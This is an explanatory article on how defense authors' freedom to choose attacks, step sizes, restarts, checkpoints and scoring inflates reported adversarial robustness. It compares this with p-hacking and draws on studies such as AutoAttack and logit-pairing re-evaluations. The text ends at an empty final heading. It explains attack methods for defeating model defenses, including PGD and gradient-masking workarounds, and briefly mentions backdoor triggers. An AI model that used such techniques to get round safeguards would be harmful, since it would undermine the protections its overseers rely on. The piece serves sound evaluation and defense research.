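# When the authors of an adversarial defense choose the attacks that test it: researcher degrees of freedom in robustness evaluation

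## What does a defense paper claim, and what is p-hacking?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but the same questions have come up again with language models. A researcher who proposes a defense (a training method, model change or filter meant to keep the model correct or safe under attack) normally supports it by reporting the share of attacked test inputs that the defended model still gets right. In most such papers, the people who built the defense also picked the attack, tuned it and decided when to stop. Psychologists have argued since 2011 about a similar freedom to make choices in their own experiments, which they call researcher degrees of freedom, and about its misuse, which they call p-hacking.

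### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example for an image classifier is a picture that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but that the model gets wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It read 99.2% of new digits correctly, but only 6.4% after they altered each image with one calculated step. Each pixel could shift by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That change is visible, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for people who write or review defense papers, notes that people can often still read a digit under that much noise.

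No model can withstand unlimited changes to its input, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Researchers limit the changes by choosing a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and a maximum size, written epsilon or ε. Under the most common norm, ℓ∞, the size of a change is the largest shift in any single pixel value. Under ℓ2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so a large change to a few pixels can be the same size as a small change to many. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, is an ℓ∞ change of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 on the second scale would let an attacker turn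 any picture into a uniform gray square, which no classifier could label better than by guessing.

A robustness claim also depends on what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and knows everything about how the defense works except the random choices it makes each time it runs. In a black-box setting, the attacker knows less and often can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Defense papers usually assume white-box access because of Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when its method is public.

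Together, these parts make a claim that others can test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, offer a template: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. Carlini and colleagues concede that such norm-limited attackers don't closely resemble real ones, but they defend the setting because it is precise and because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

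### How projected gradient descent works

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used both to train and to test their networks. PGD adjusts the image to raise the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The model's weights stay fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to lower the loss. For the ℓ∞ norm, PGD works as follows.

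1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size, α, in that direction.
3. Project: if any pixel value now lies more than ε from its original, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times, then check whether the model misclassifies the result.
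5. Restart from another random point, as many times as planned, and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

Each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where α is the step size, L is the loss, y is the correct label and Proj is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with an ε of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps. A pixel with a value of 120 can then range from 112 to 128. Suppose a run starts that pixel at 125 and the loss rises with brightness. The first step takes it to 127, the second to 129, and the projection cuts it back to 128. All 3,072 values in the image move at once. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original image. That one step cut the digit reader's accuracy to 6.4%.

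Restarts matter because a run can end on a local peak of the loss where the model still gives the right label. To see how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, both for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial examples that an attack finds during training. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. The experiment is good evidence about the networks they tried, but not much evidence about a defense that alters how gradients behave.

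### True and measured robust accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, so an image x with label y counts only if the model answers y for every x′ within ε of x. Measured robust accuracy includes the image if the model answers y for the few x′ that the attack tried. Any image that counts toward the true figure therefore also counts toward the measured one, so on the same images and with correct scoring, the measured figure is never lower than the true one. A small test set adds ordinary sampling error in both directions.

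Nobody can compute a network's true robust accuracy by brute force. With an ε of 8, a typical CIFAR-10 pixel value has 17 allowed levels. If all 3,072 values in an image have that many, the number of possible images has more than 3,700 digits. An attack searches a tiny part of that space, and what it finds depends on its settings. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network in several ways at the same ε. Its accuracy was 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. They put the lowest figure in their summary, but they could have truthfully reported 93.2% if they had stopped at 40 steps.

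An evaluation that uses several attacks also needs to combine their results image by image. Suppose one attack breaks the first, second and third of ten images, and another breaks the third, fourth and fifth. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who can use either one breaks five images, so the correct figure is 50%. Athalye and colleagues recommend this per-image count.

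Papers on language models more often report an attack success rate, the share of the attacker's goals that an attack achieved. The "error" in these papers is usually a harmful or forbidden answer. A judge must decide which answers qualify, so the rate also depends on the judge, as well as on how repeated attempts are counted.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the defense has disabled the attack. In the second case, called gradient masking, the defense interferes with the gradients that the attack follows, but the adversarial examples still exist. For example, a filter might round each pixel value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the classifier. This function is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the filter can use the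 real staircase to compute the model's answer and a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues developed this substitution and named it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They then examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose papers all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within the original papers' threat models, the new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

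Masking can be hard to spot. Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms, such as a one-step attack that outperforms an iterative one, and cautioned that the list might miss cases. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other authors came to treat the list as a sufficient test anyway, and they argue that it cannot be conclusive.

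The ramp-for-staircase trick is an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs after the defense is complete, knowing how it works. Almost no defense papers included one in 2017. By 2020 nearly all did, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen published defenses, almost all of which had passed an adaptive attack by their own authors, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defenses fail overall, but it shows that an author can sincerely attempt an adaptive attack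 and still miss one that works.

### P-values and researcher degrees of freedom

The comparison with psychology starts with the p-value. Suppose an experimenter plays different songs to two groups of people and compares their moods. The null hypothesis is that the song makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the statistical model hold. Wasserstein and Lazar stress in the American Statistical Association's position statement, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, that it is not the probability that chance produced the result. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. If the song has no effect and the experimenter runs one test, fixed in advance, there is a 5% chance of a significant result, which would be a false positive.

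The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test. With k independent tests, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is nearly 10% for two tests and about 40% for ten. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) found the same 40% when they simulated a researcher who measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports one that reached significance. Larger samples did not lower this rate. Stefan and Schönbrodt define p-hacking broadly, as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one, and describe twelve ways of doing it.

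P-hacking relies on what *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) calls researcher degrees of freedom, the choices in collecting, analyzing and reporting data that a researcher could reasonably have made differently. In roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, Simmons and colleagues found that researchers who discarded implausibly fast reactions used cutoffs of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one happens to produce a significant result.

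To measure how much such choices matter, they simulated experiments with no real effect, using 20 observations in each of two groups as the baseline. The simulated researcher could make up to four such choices and succeeded if any permitted analysis gave a significant result. Each success rate comes from 15,000 simulated samples.

| What the simulated researcher could do | False positives at p < 0.05 |
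|---|---|
| Choose between two related outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test was not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome measures and added observations | 14.4% |
| Outcome measures, added observations and gender | 30.9% |
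| All four | 60.7% |

With all four, a researcher would get a statistically significant result more than half the time when no real effect existed. Even at the stricter threshold of p < 0.01, the combined false-positive rate was 21.5%.

Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated p-hacking with real participants. They reported that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their birth dates, than students who heard a different song (p = 0.040). Every statement in the report was true, but it omitted a third song, several other questions, and the fact that the experimenters had checked the results after about every ten participants. It also presented only the analysis that adjusted for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

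The 60.7% is the chance of a false positive when a researcher uses all of these freedoms and no effect exists, not the share of published findings that are false. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head and colleagues (2015) text-mined the scientific literature and concluded that p-hacking is widespread. But its influence seemed weak relative to the real effects being measured, and they doubted that it had drastically altered the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool many studies.

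### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, regretted the spread of the term "p-hacking" because "hacking" suggests someone who tries one analysis after another until something works. Researchers who know they ran only one analysis therefore conclude that the criticism cannot apply to them, but Gelman and Loken argue that it can.

An analysis is defined by a set of choices, φ, and applied to data, y. Under preregistration, a time-stamped public commitment to the analysis before the results are known, φ is fixed and the p-value has its usual meaning. In outright fishing, the researcher tries many versions of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken consider the typical case to lie between these two. The researcher runs one analysis, but φ depends on y because different data would have made a different analysis seem natural. A p-value depends on what would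 have happened with other data. If the researcher would have run other tests on those data, each with its own chance of a false positive, the overall chance of a false positive exceeds 5% even though the researcher ran only one test.

Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. A difference only among men would fit the theory, since one could argue that men are more ideological. A difference only among women would also fit, since women might respond more to context. So would an effect only with the health care questions, since health care could be seen as the more politically charged topic. A researcher who sees one of these patterns, tests it and finds p < 0.05 does not feel that they have searched for a result. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and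 also from choices in analysis*, adds that choices about how to prepare the data create forking paths just as choices about which test to run do.

Gelman and Loken give an example in a later version of the argument, *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014). Three psychologists, Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl, had found a strong, significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of gray as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample with a fixed protocol. Their first estimate implied a 99% chance of another significant result, but the new result was not significant (p = 0.59). Gelman and Loken note that forking paths do less damage where real effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

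### The author of the defense as the author of the test

Just as a psychologist makes flexible choices in getting from data to a p-value, the author of a defense paper makes many in measuring the finished model's robust accuracy: the attack's loss function, its step size, the number of steps and restarts, and above all whether the attack was strong enough. The author makes these choices after working on the defense for months and hoping that it holds. When a standard attack fails, the author can conclude that the defense works and stop there, or suspect that the attack was poor and do more work.

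Carlini and colleagues ask authors at this point to try as hard as they can to show that their own defense is ineffective. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool." They add that attacks often fail only because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them, and that such mistakes are hard to notice. Outsiders catch some of them, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that only one paper re-evaluates earlier defenses for every ten that propose new ones. A single re-evaluation can cover a dozen defenses, but a reader usually has only the author's own attack by which to judge a new defense.

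## Which choices does the defender make?

An author who reports 55% robust accuracy for a new defense has made about ten choices that affect that number. Epsilon and the norm are part of the threat model, so changing either one changes the claim. The attack algorithm, step size, number of steps, restarts and random draws determine only how hard the author searches for adversarial examples within that threat model. Running PGD for 20 steps instead of 1,000 weakens the evidence for the claim but doesn't change the claim itself. The other choices concern the test images, the scoring, the version of the model and the defenses it is compared with.

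| Choice | Values in published evaluations | What raises the measured figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and loss function | PGD with the usual training loss, or several different attacks | A loss whose gradient vanishes on this model |
| Step size | ε/100 to 2ε | A step too small or too large for this model |
| Steps | 10 to 1,000 | Fewer steps |
| Restarts | 1 to 180 | Fewer restarts |
| Random draws per gradient, for randomized defenses | 1 to 20 | Fewer draws |
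| Epsilon and norm | On CIFAR-10, 8/255 or 4/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 | A smaller epsilon, or the norm used in training |
| Test images | 1,000 to 10,000 | A sample that happens to be easy |
| Denominator | All images, or those first classified correctly | Only those first classified correctly |
| Checkpoint | Last, or best during training | The best one |
| Rival defenses | The author's own retraining, or published figures | Poorly trained rivals (this raises the new defense's lead, not its score) |

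Even a defender who chooses among only four attacks, four step counts, three restart settings, three epsilons and two subsets of images has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 288 possible evaluations of one finished model. Each epsilon is a separate claim, so each claim has 96 possible evaluations, 48 on each subset. Those 48 all estimate the same robust accuracy on the same images, and the lowest result is the closest to the truth. A reader who sees only one result cannot tell how it compares with the other 47.

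A defender can choose from many more attacks than the well-known ones. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) split these attacks into components and recombined them. The components were four loss functions, three ways of weighting the pixels, three norms, four optimizers and two optional steps. They combine into 576 attacks, of which researchers had previously explored eight. No attack was best everywhere, and the ranking changed with the data, the threat model and whether the model had gone through adversarial training.

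### How hard to search

The usual loss for PGD is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain that this loss can fail when p is very close to 1, because every term in the gradient then has a factor close to zero and the computer may round the result to exactly zero. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny value would still move a pixel, but a zero leaves it unchanged. Multiplying a model's raw class scores by 1,000 can cause this failure without making the model more robust, since it pushes p toward 1 but changes none of the model's answers. An attacker can avoid the problem with a different loss, such as the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, which is positive exactly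 when the model makes a mistake.

An attack's step size can be too small or too large. With an ε of 8, ten steps of 0.5 move a pixel by at most 5, so an attack that starts from the original image never reaches the edge of the allowed range. With a step of 16, every pixel that moves lands on one edge or the other, and the attack never tries the values between. Croce and Hein compared fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models. A step of ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, but 2ε worked best on some defenses that masked gradients. An author who reuses a step size from an earlier paper may therefore unknowingly choose a poor one for the new model.

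More steps and restarts cannot weaken an attack that keeps the best result so far. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8 usually stop improving in fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, though one case needed a million. They also advise trying random starting points and note that using at least ten has worked well in the past. But a high step count is weak evidence by itself, because Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few steps. The defender also chooses which implementation of an attack to run. *AttackBench* (2024), which gave attacks a common budget of 1,000 steps, included original implementations alongside library versions to check for inconsistencies.

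Some defenses use randomness, for example by adding noise to each image before classifying it. The gradient then varies from run to run, and a single gradient may point in a useless direction, so the attacker averages several. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, proposes at least 50 draws when testing defenses that clean images with a generative model, because earlier evaluations drew too few and overstated robustness.

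Repeated tries can also make a randomized defense look worse than it is. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that its classifier will probably reject even an unaltered image at least once if it runs often enough. If a model classifies an unaltered image correctly 99% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Counting any error as a successful attack would therefore attribute the model's own random errors to the attack. Croce and Hein instead averaged the results over five runs.

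### What the attacker may do

Carlini and colleagues say that critics should judge a defense under the threat model its authors state. If the authors claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger ℓ2 change does not refute the claim, however small the change is under ℓ∞. A narrow threat model therefore leaves fewer ways to refute a defense, but readers can see the restriction. For one randomized CIFAR-10 classifier that Croce and Hein examined, the developers had reported 47.6% robust accuracy at an epsilon of 8/255 and 72.6% at 4/255. A stronger search for adversarial examples later lowered both figures, but the gap between them was not a sign of bad practice, because they measure robustness to changes of different sizes.

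Limiting what the attacker knows is more contentious. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) defends such limits with evidence from a commercial phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot fake versions of company websites. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring, cropping or stretching a logo or changing the style of the company's name. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had computed a gradient, though they concede that they cannot prove this. Their sample also leaves out any page that the detector confidently passed as harmless, which is where the most successful attacks would be.

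The same researchers show how hard it is to set a limit on an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winners sent only 320 queries, but it took two people until the last day of the 42-day contest. The third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. A threat model that capped queries at 500 would allow the winners' attack and exclude the other, even though the winners' attack took far more labor. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want threat models to include the resources both sides use, including human time.

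Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defenses against attackers with limited knowledge are worth studying because such attackers are a likely threat. They also consider it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and call resistance to one a bare minimum. For a company deciding what to deploy, Apruzzese and colleagues have the better case. But results against weak attackers support claims only about weak attackers, so a paper that claims white-box robustness still needs white-box attacks.

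A threat model should limit what the attacker can do, not which attacks the author tries. Carlini and colleagues observe that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. A dispute over an image defense called Sabre shows how an author can confuse these two kinds of limit. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of Sabre's evaluation, includes replies from its developers. They answered the standard advice to try random noise as an attack by saying that their threat model covered only gradient-based white-box attacks. But anyone who can read a model's weights can also add random noise to an image. The developers had also taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work.

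Standard labels such as "white-box" do little to prevent misunderstandings about what the attacker knows. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper in which a white-box attacker knows the training data and another in which the attacker does not. A third paper used "gray-box" for an attacker almost identical to the second paper's. An author who writes only "white-box" leaves part of the threat model unspecified and can decide it after seeing the results.

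### Which images count, and how

Strong attacks are slow, so many authors test on a sample of images. For a robust accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). At a measured 50%, that gives:

- 40.2% to 59.8% on 100 images;
- 46.9% to 53.1% on 1,000 images;
- 49.0% to 51.0% on 10,000 images, the size of the full CIFAR-10 test set.

If two defenses are tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, sampling error can put their accuracies 4 points apart. Testing both on the same images usually reduces this error. Sampling error is as likely to lower a defense's measured accuracy as to raise it, unless the author chooses the sample after seeing results. An author who drew five independent samples of 1,000 and reported the best result would raise the reported accuracy by about 1.8 points on average.

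Small samples remain common even with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that authors would not have to tune anything. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 validation images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lacked the computing power for the full test, so it used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and dropped one of the four attacks as ineffective on its models. The paper disclosed these changes and estimated that its figures were about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard. It also applied the same changes to the baseline models, which keeps the comparison roughly fair.

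The choice of denominator can change the reported figure much more, even when the attack stays the same. Suppose a model classifies 8,500 of 10,000 unaltered images correctly and still gets 5,100 right under attack. Its robust accuracy is 51% of all images, but 60% of those it originally got right. Carlini and colleagues note a third rule, which counts an attack as successful if it changes the model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. If the attack fails to change the answer on 300 of the 1,500 images the model originally got wrong, those images also count in the defense's favor, and its score is 5,400 of 10,000, or 54%. Each figure is correct under its own rule, and a reader can convert the 60% to the 51% if the paper also gives the accuracy on unaltered images.

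### Which model, against which rivals

Training produces a series of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the author decides which one to report. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested the model throughout. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end. The early checkpoint's advantage is real, but picking it by its score on the test images leaks information from the test. This raised the score only slightly, since a smaller network reached 53.1% when Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint with 1,000 images held out from training, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set.

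The larger problem is comparing a defense that was stopped early with one that was not. The 56.6% reported for TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, came from an early checkpoint, and many researchers took it as a substantial advance on the older method. Rice and colleagues stopped the older method early too, used the same network design and the same 20-step attack, and got 57.7%. According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), selecting a checkpoint on held-out images has since become the default. The choice of checkpoint also matters less when the training set includes millions of generated images, because the best checkpoint then comes at the end of training.

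Defenders can also put a competing method at a disadvantage without noticing. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the training settings behind about 20 published methods. Training length ranged from 30 to 300 passes through the data, and weight decay, a penalty that keeps the model's weights small, varied fivefold. A slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%, which may exceed the gain from the proposed method. Rerunning a competing method's released code therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test.

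A fair comparison with earlier defenses also requires attacks of comparable strength. Carlini and colleagues advise authors to cite the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for an earlier defense. If its developers claimed 99% and a later attack cut this to 80%, authors should cite 80%. This is the right figure for the old defense, but it can make the new one look stronger by comparison, because no outsider has attacked the new one yet. Using identical attack settings does not ensure a fair comparison either. If the new model masks its gradients and the old one does not, a PGD attack that is strong against the old model is nearly useless against the new one.

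### What surveys of defense papers have found

The most direct evidence on authors' habits comes from defenses for graph neural networks. These models classify items using the links between them, and an attacker tries to mislead them by adding or removing links. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) categorized 49 such defenses from major conferences and journals and found that virtually none had faced an adaptive attack, naming two exceptions. Defense authors usually computed an attack on an undefended network and then applied the same altered links to the defended one. Often they did not say so. Some wrote only that they had used PGD, when they had almost certainly run it on the undefended network.

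Mujkanovic and colleagues then picked seven popular defenses before running any experiments. They retuned the defenses to be as robust as possible and designed an adaptive attack for each. The attacks still lowered robustness, summed over a range of attack sizes, by 40% on average, and almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended network when the attacker targeted the whole graph. The seven include both of the exceptions, so even authors who had tried an adaptive attack had overestimated their defenses. A first working attack took about half an hour for one defense and three days for another. Seven prominent defenses, tested mainly on two small datasets, are not enough to estimate a failure rate for all 49, but the results show that the missing test was often within the original authors' reach.

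A later survey, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), covers 183 papers on backdoor defenses published between 2018 and 2025. These defenses protect against an attacker who tampers with training so that a hidden trigger later makes the model misbehave. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Authors typically tried one to five attacks, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021. The 58% may be an overestimate, since "considering" an adaptive attacker can mean as little as it did for Sabre, and Abad and colleagues also write that authors almost never test against attackers who know the defense.

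Researchers who publish attacks make convenient choices too. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), a position paper, cites reviews that found weak controls in privacy attacks on language models, and found attacks on training data that work best under unusually favorable conditions. It argues that the field judges defenses more harshly, since an attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model while a defense must hold up across many models, datasets and attackers. Part of that asymmetry arises because one working example proves that an attack is possible, whereas a claim of robustness covers every input that the threat model allows.

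## How far can the choice of attack move the reported number?

Researchers can measure how much the attack matters by testing one defense twice and changing only the attack. In published comparisons, the drop in robust accuracy has ranged from zero to more than 60 percentage points. Few of these comparisons changed only the attack, because some researchers had to retrain the defense and others also changed the scoring.

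### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty grows with the difference between the network's raw class scores, or logits, for a training image and for its adversarial version. This trains the network to give the two images similar scores as well as the same label. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reported 27.9% accuracy against targeted white-box attacks with an epsilon of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defense.

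The 27.9% was the lowest result from eight similar attacks. All eight followed the gradient for at most ten steps, and they differed mainly in their starting point, their target class and whether they took one step or several.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released ImageNet model at the same epsilon. Raising the number of PGD steps in the developers' own code from 20 to 100 cut accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps in a fresh implementation, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack obtained its chosen label on 98.6% of images. Logit pairing had sometimes made the loss around an image bumpier, so PGD needed more steps than on an undefended network, but accuracy on both networks still fell to roughly 0%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but said that their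 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. The extra steps explain why the released model failed, but nobody has shown that the original models would have failed the same way.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) varied the attack's step size, number of steps and number of random starts. They attacked another released logit pairing model, built for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They also trained their own versions of two methods from the original logit pairing paper that need less computation. One of these, logit squeezing, penalizes large class scores and uses no adversarial examples in training. Each figure below is robust accuracy on 1,000 images.

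| Model | Default PGD, one start | Larger and more steps, one start | The same steps, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training, Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

The strongest attack used 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on Tiny ImageNet. Restarts mattered so much for logit squeezing because, on some images, PGD found an adversarial example only from rare starting points. If one start in 1,000 works, a single run has a 0.1% chance of success, while 10,000 runs will almost certainly succeed at least once. A different kind of attack would not necessarily have exposed the problem. SPSA, which doesn't use the model's gradients, still left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST after one run.

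On Tiny ImageNet, the weak attack also ranked the defenses incorrectly. Logit pairing led adversarial training by 6 points under default PGD but trailed it by 13 under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues still saw a possible benefit on MNIST, where a model trained on an even mix of ordinary and adversarial images kept 89.9% accuracy with logit pairing and 88.2% without it. They could not tell whether this small gain reflected real robustness or only a more distorted loss.

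### AutoAttack

Mosbach and colleagues found good settings by searching a grid of step sizes and step counts for each model. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, needs no such search, because it runs four attacks with the same settings on every ordinary, non-random model:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that follows the usual cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-DLR adjusts its step size in the same way but follows a loss that does not depend on the scale of the class scores.
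- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, then checks whether that change is within epsilon.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's output scores and up to 5,000 queries.

The two APGD attacks start with a step size of 2ε and run for 100 steps. At preset checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving it, they continue from the best point found so far. This lets them explore the allowed range with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

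The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, deals with the vanishing gradients that very confident models can cause. When the model is right, the loss is minus the gap between its top two scores, divided by the gap between its highest and third-highest. For scores of 10, 7 and 2, that is −3/8. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged, so inflated scores no longer make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time, trying the nine with the highest scores.

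The choice of loss can determine whether a model appears robust. One CIFAR-10 model had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. Under APGD, it classified 89.5% of images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy loss, but only 0.5% when the attack used a different loss and five restarts.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. This helped in testing k-winners-take-all, a 2020 defense that makes the classifier's output jump abruptly as the image changes. Its paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. FAB broke nothing, the two APGD attacks left 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack left 20.4%. The four together left 18.5%. Even that was too high, since Croce and Hein got 8.0% on 500 images using Square Attack alone with more queries and restarts.

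Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, and the median of the differences they list is 3.9 percentage points.

| Fall from the published robust accuracy | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 points, or no fall | 28 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| More than 30 points | 8 |

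Some of the smaller differences may be sampling error, because several papers had tested on only part of the test set. The largest drop was on MNIST, from 64.25% to 0%.

Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of standard adversarial training fell only slightly. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues went from 47.0% to 44.0%, and their MNIST network from 89.6% to 88.5%. The one model whose accuracy did not fall had a published figure of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Its developers had already attacked it with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. These figures describe the field in 2020, but they changed how its defenses compared. One model with a published accuracy of 66.9% fell to 26.9%, well below the 44.0% of the older CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Adversarial training does not always prevent gradient masking, though. Talluri cites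 later work that found masking in TRADES, a popular variant, under some training settings.

Defenses with a random component did worse. Croce and Hein compared their results with the published accuracy in nine cases, with some models tested at two epsilons, and their figure was lower every time, by 5.9 to 37.7 points. One randomized classifier dropped from 47.6% to 9.9% at an epsilon of 8/255, and from 72.6% to 48.0% at 4/255.

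Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defenses and do not present it as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reflects this by listing both the AutoAttack result and the best known accuracy for each of more than 120 models (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

### A bug in the evaluation code

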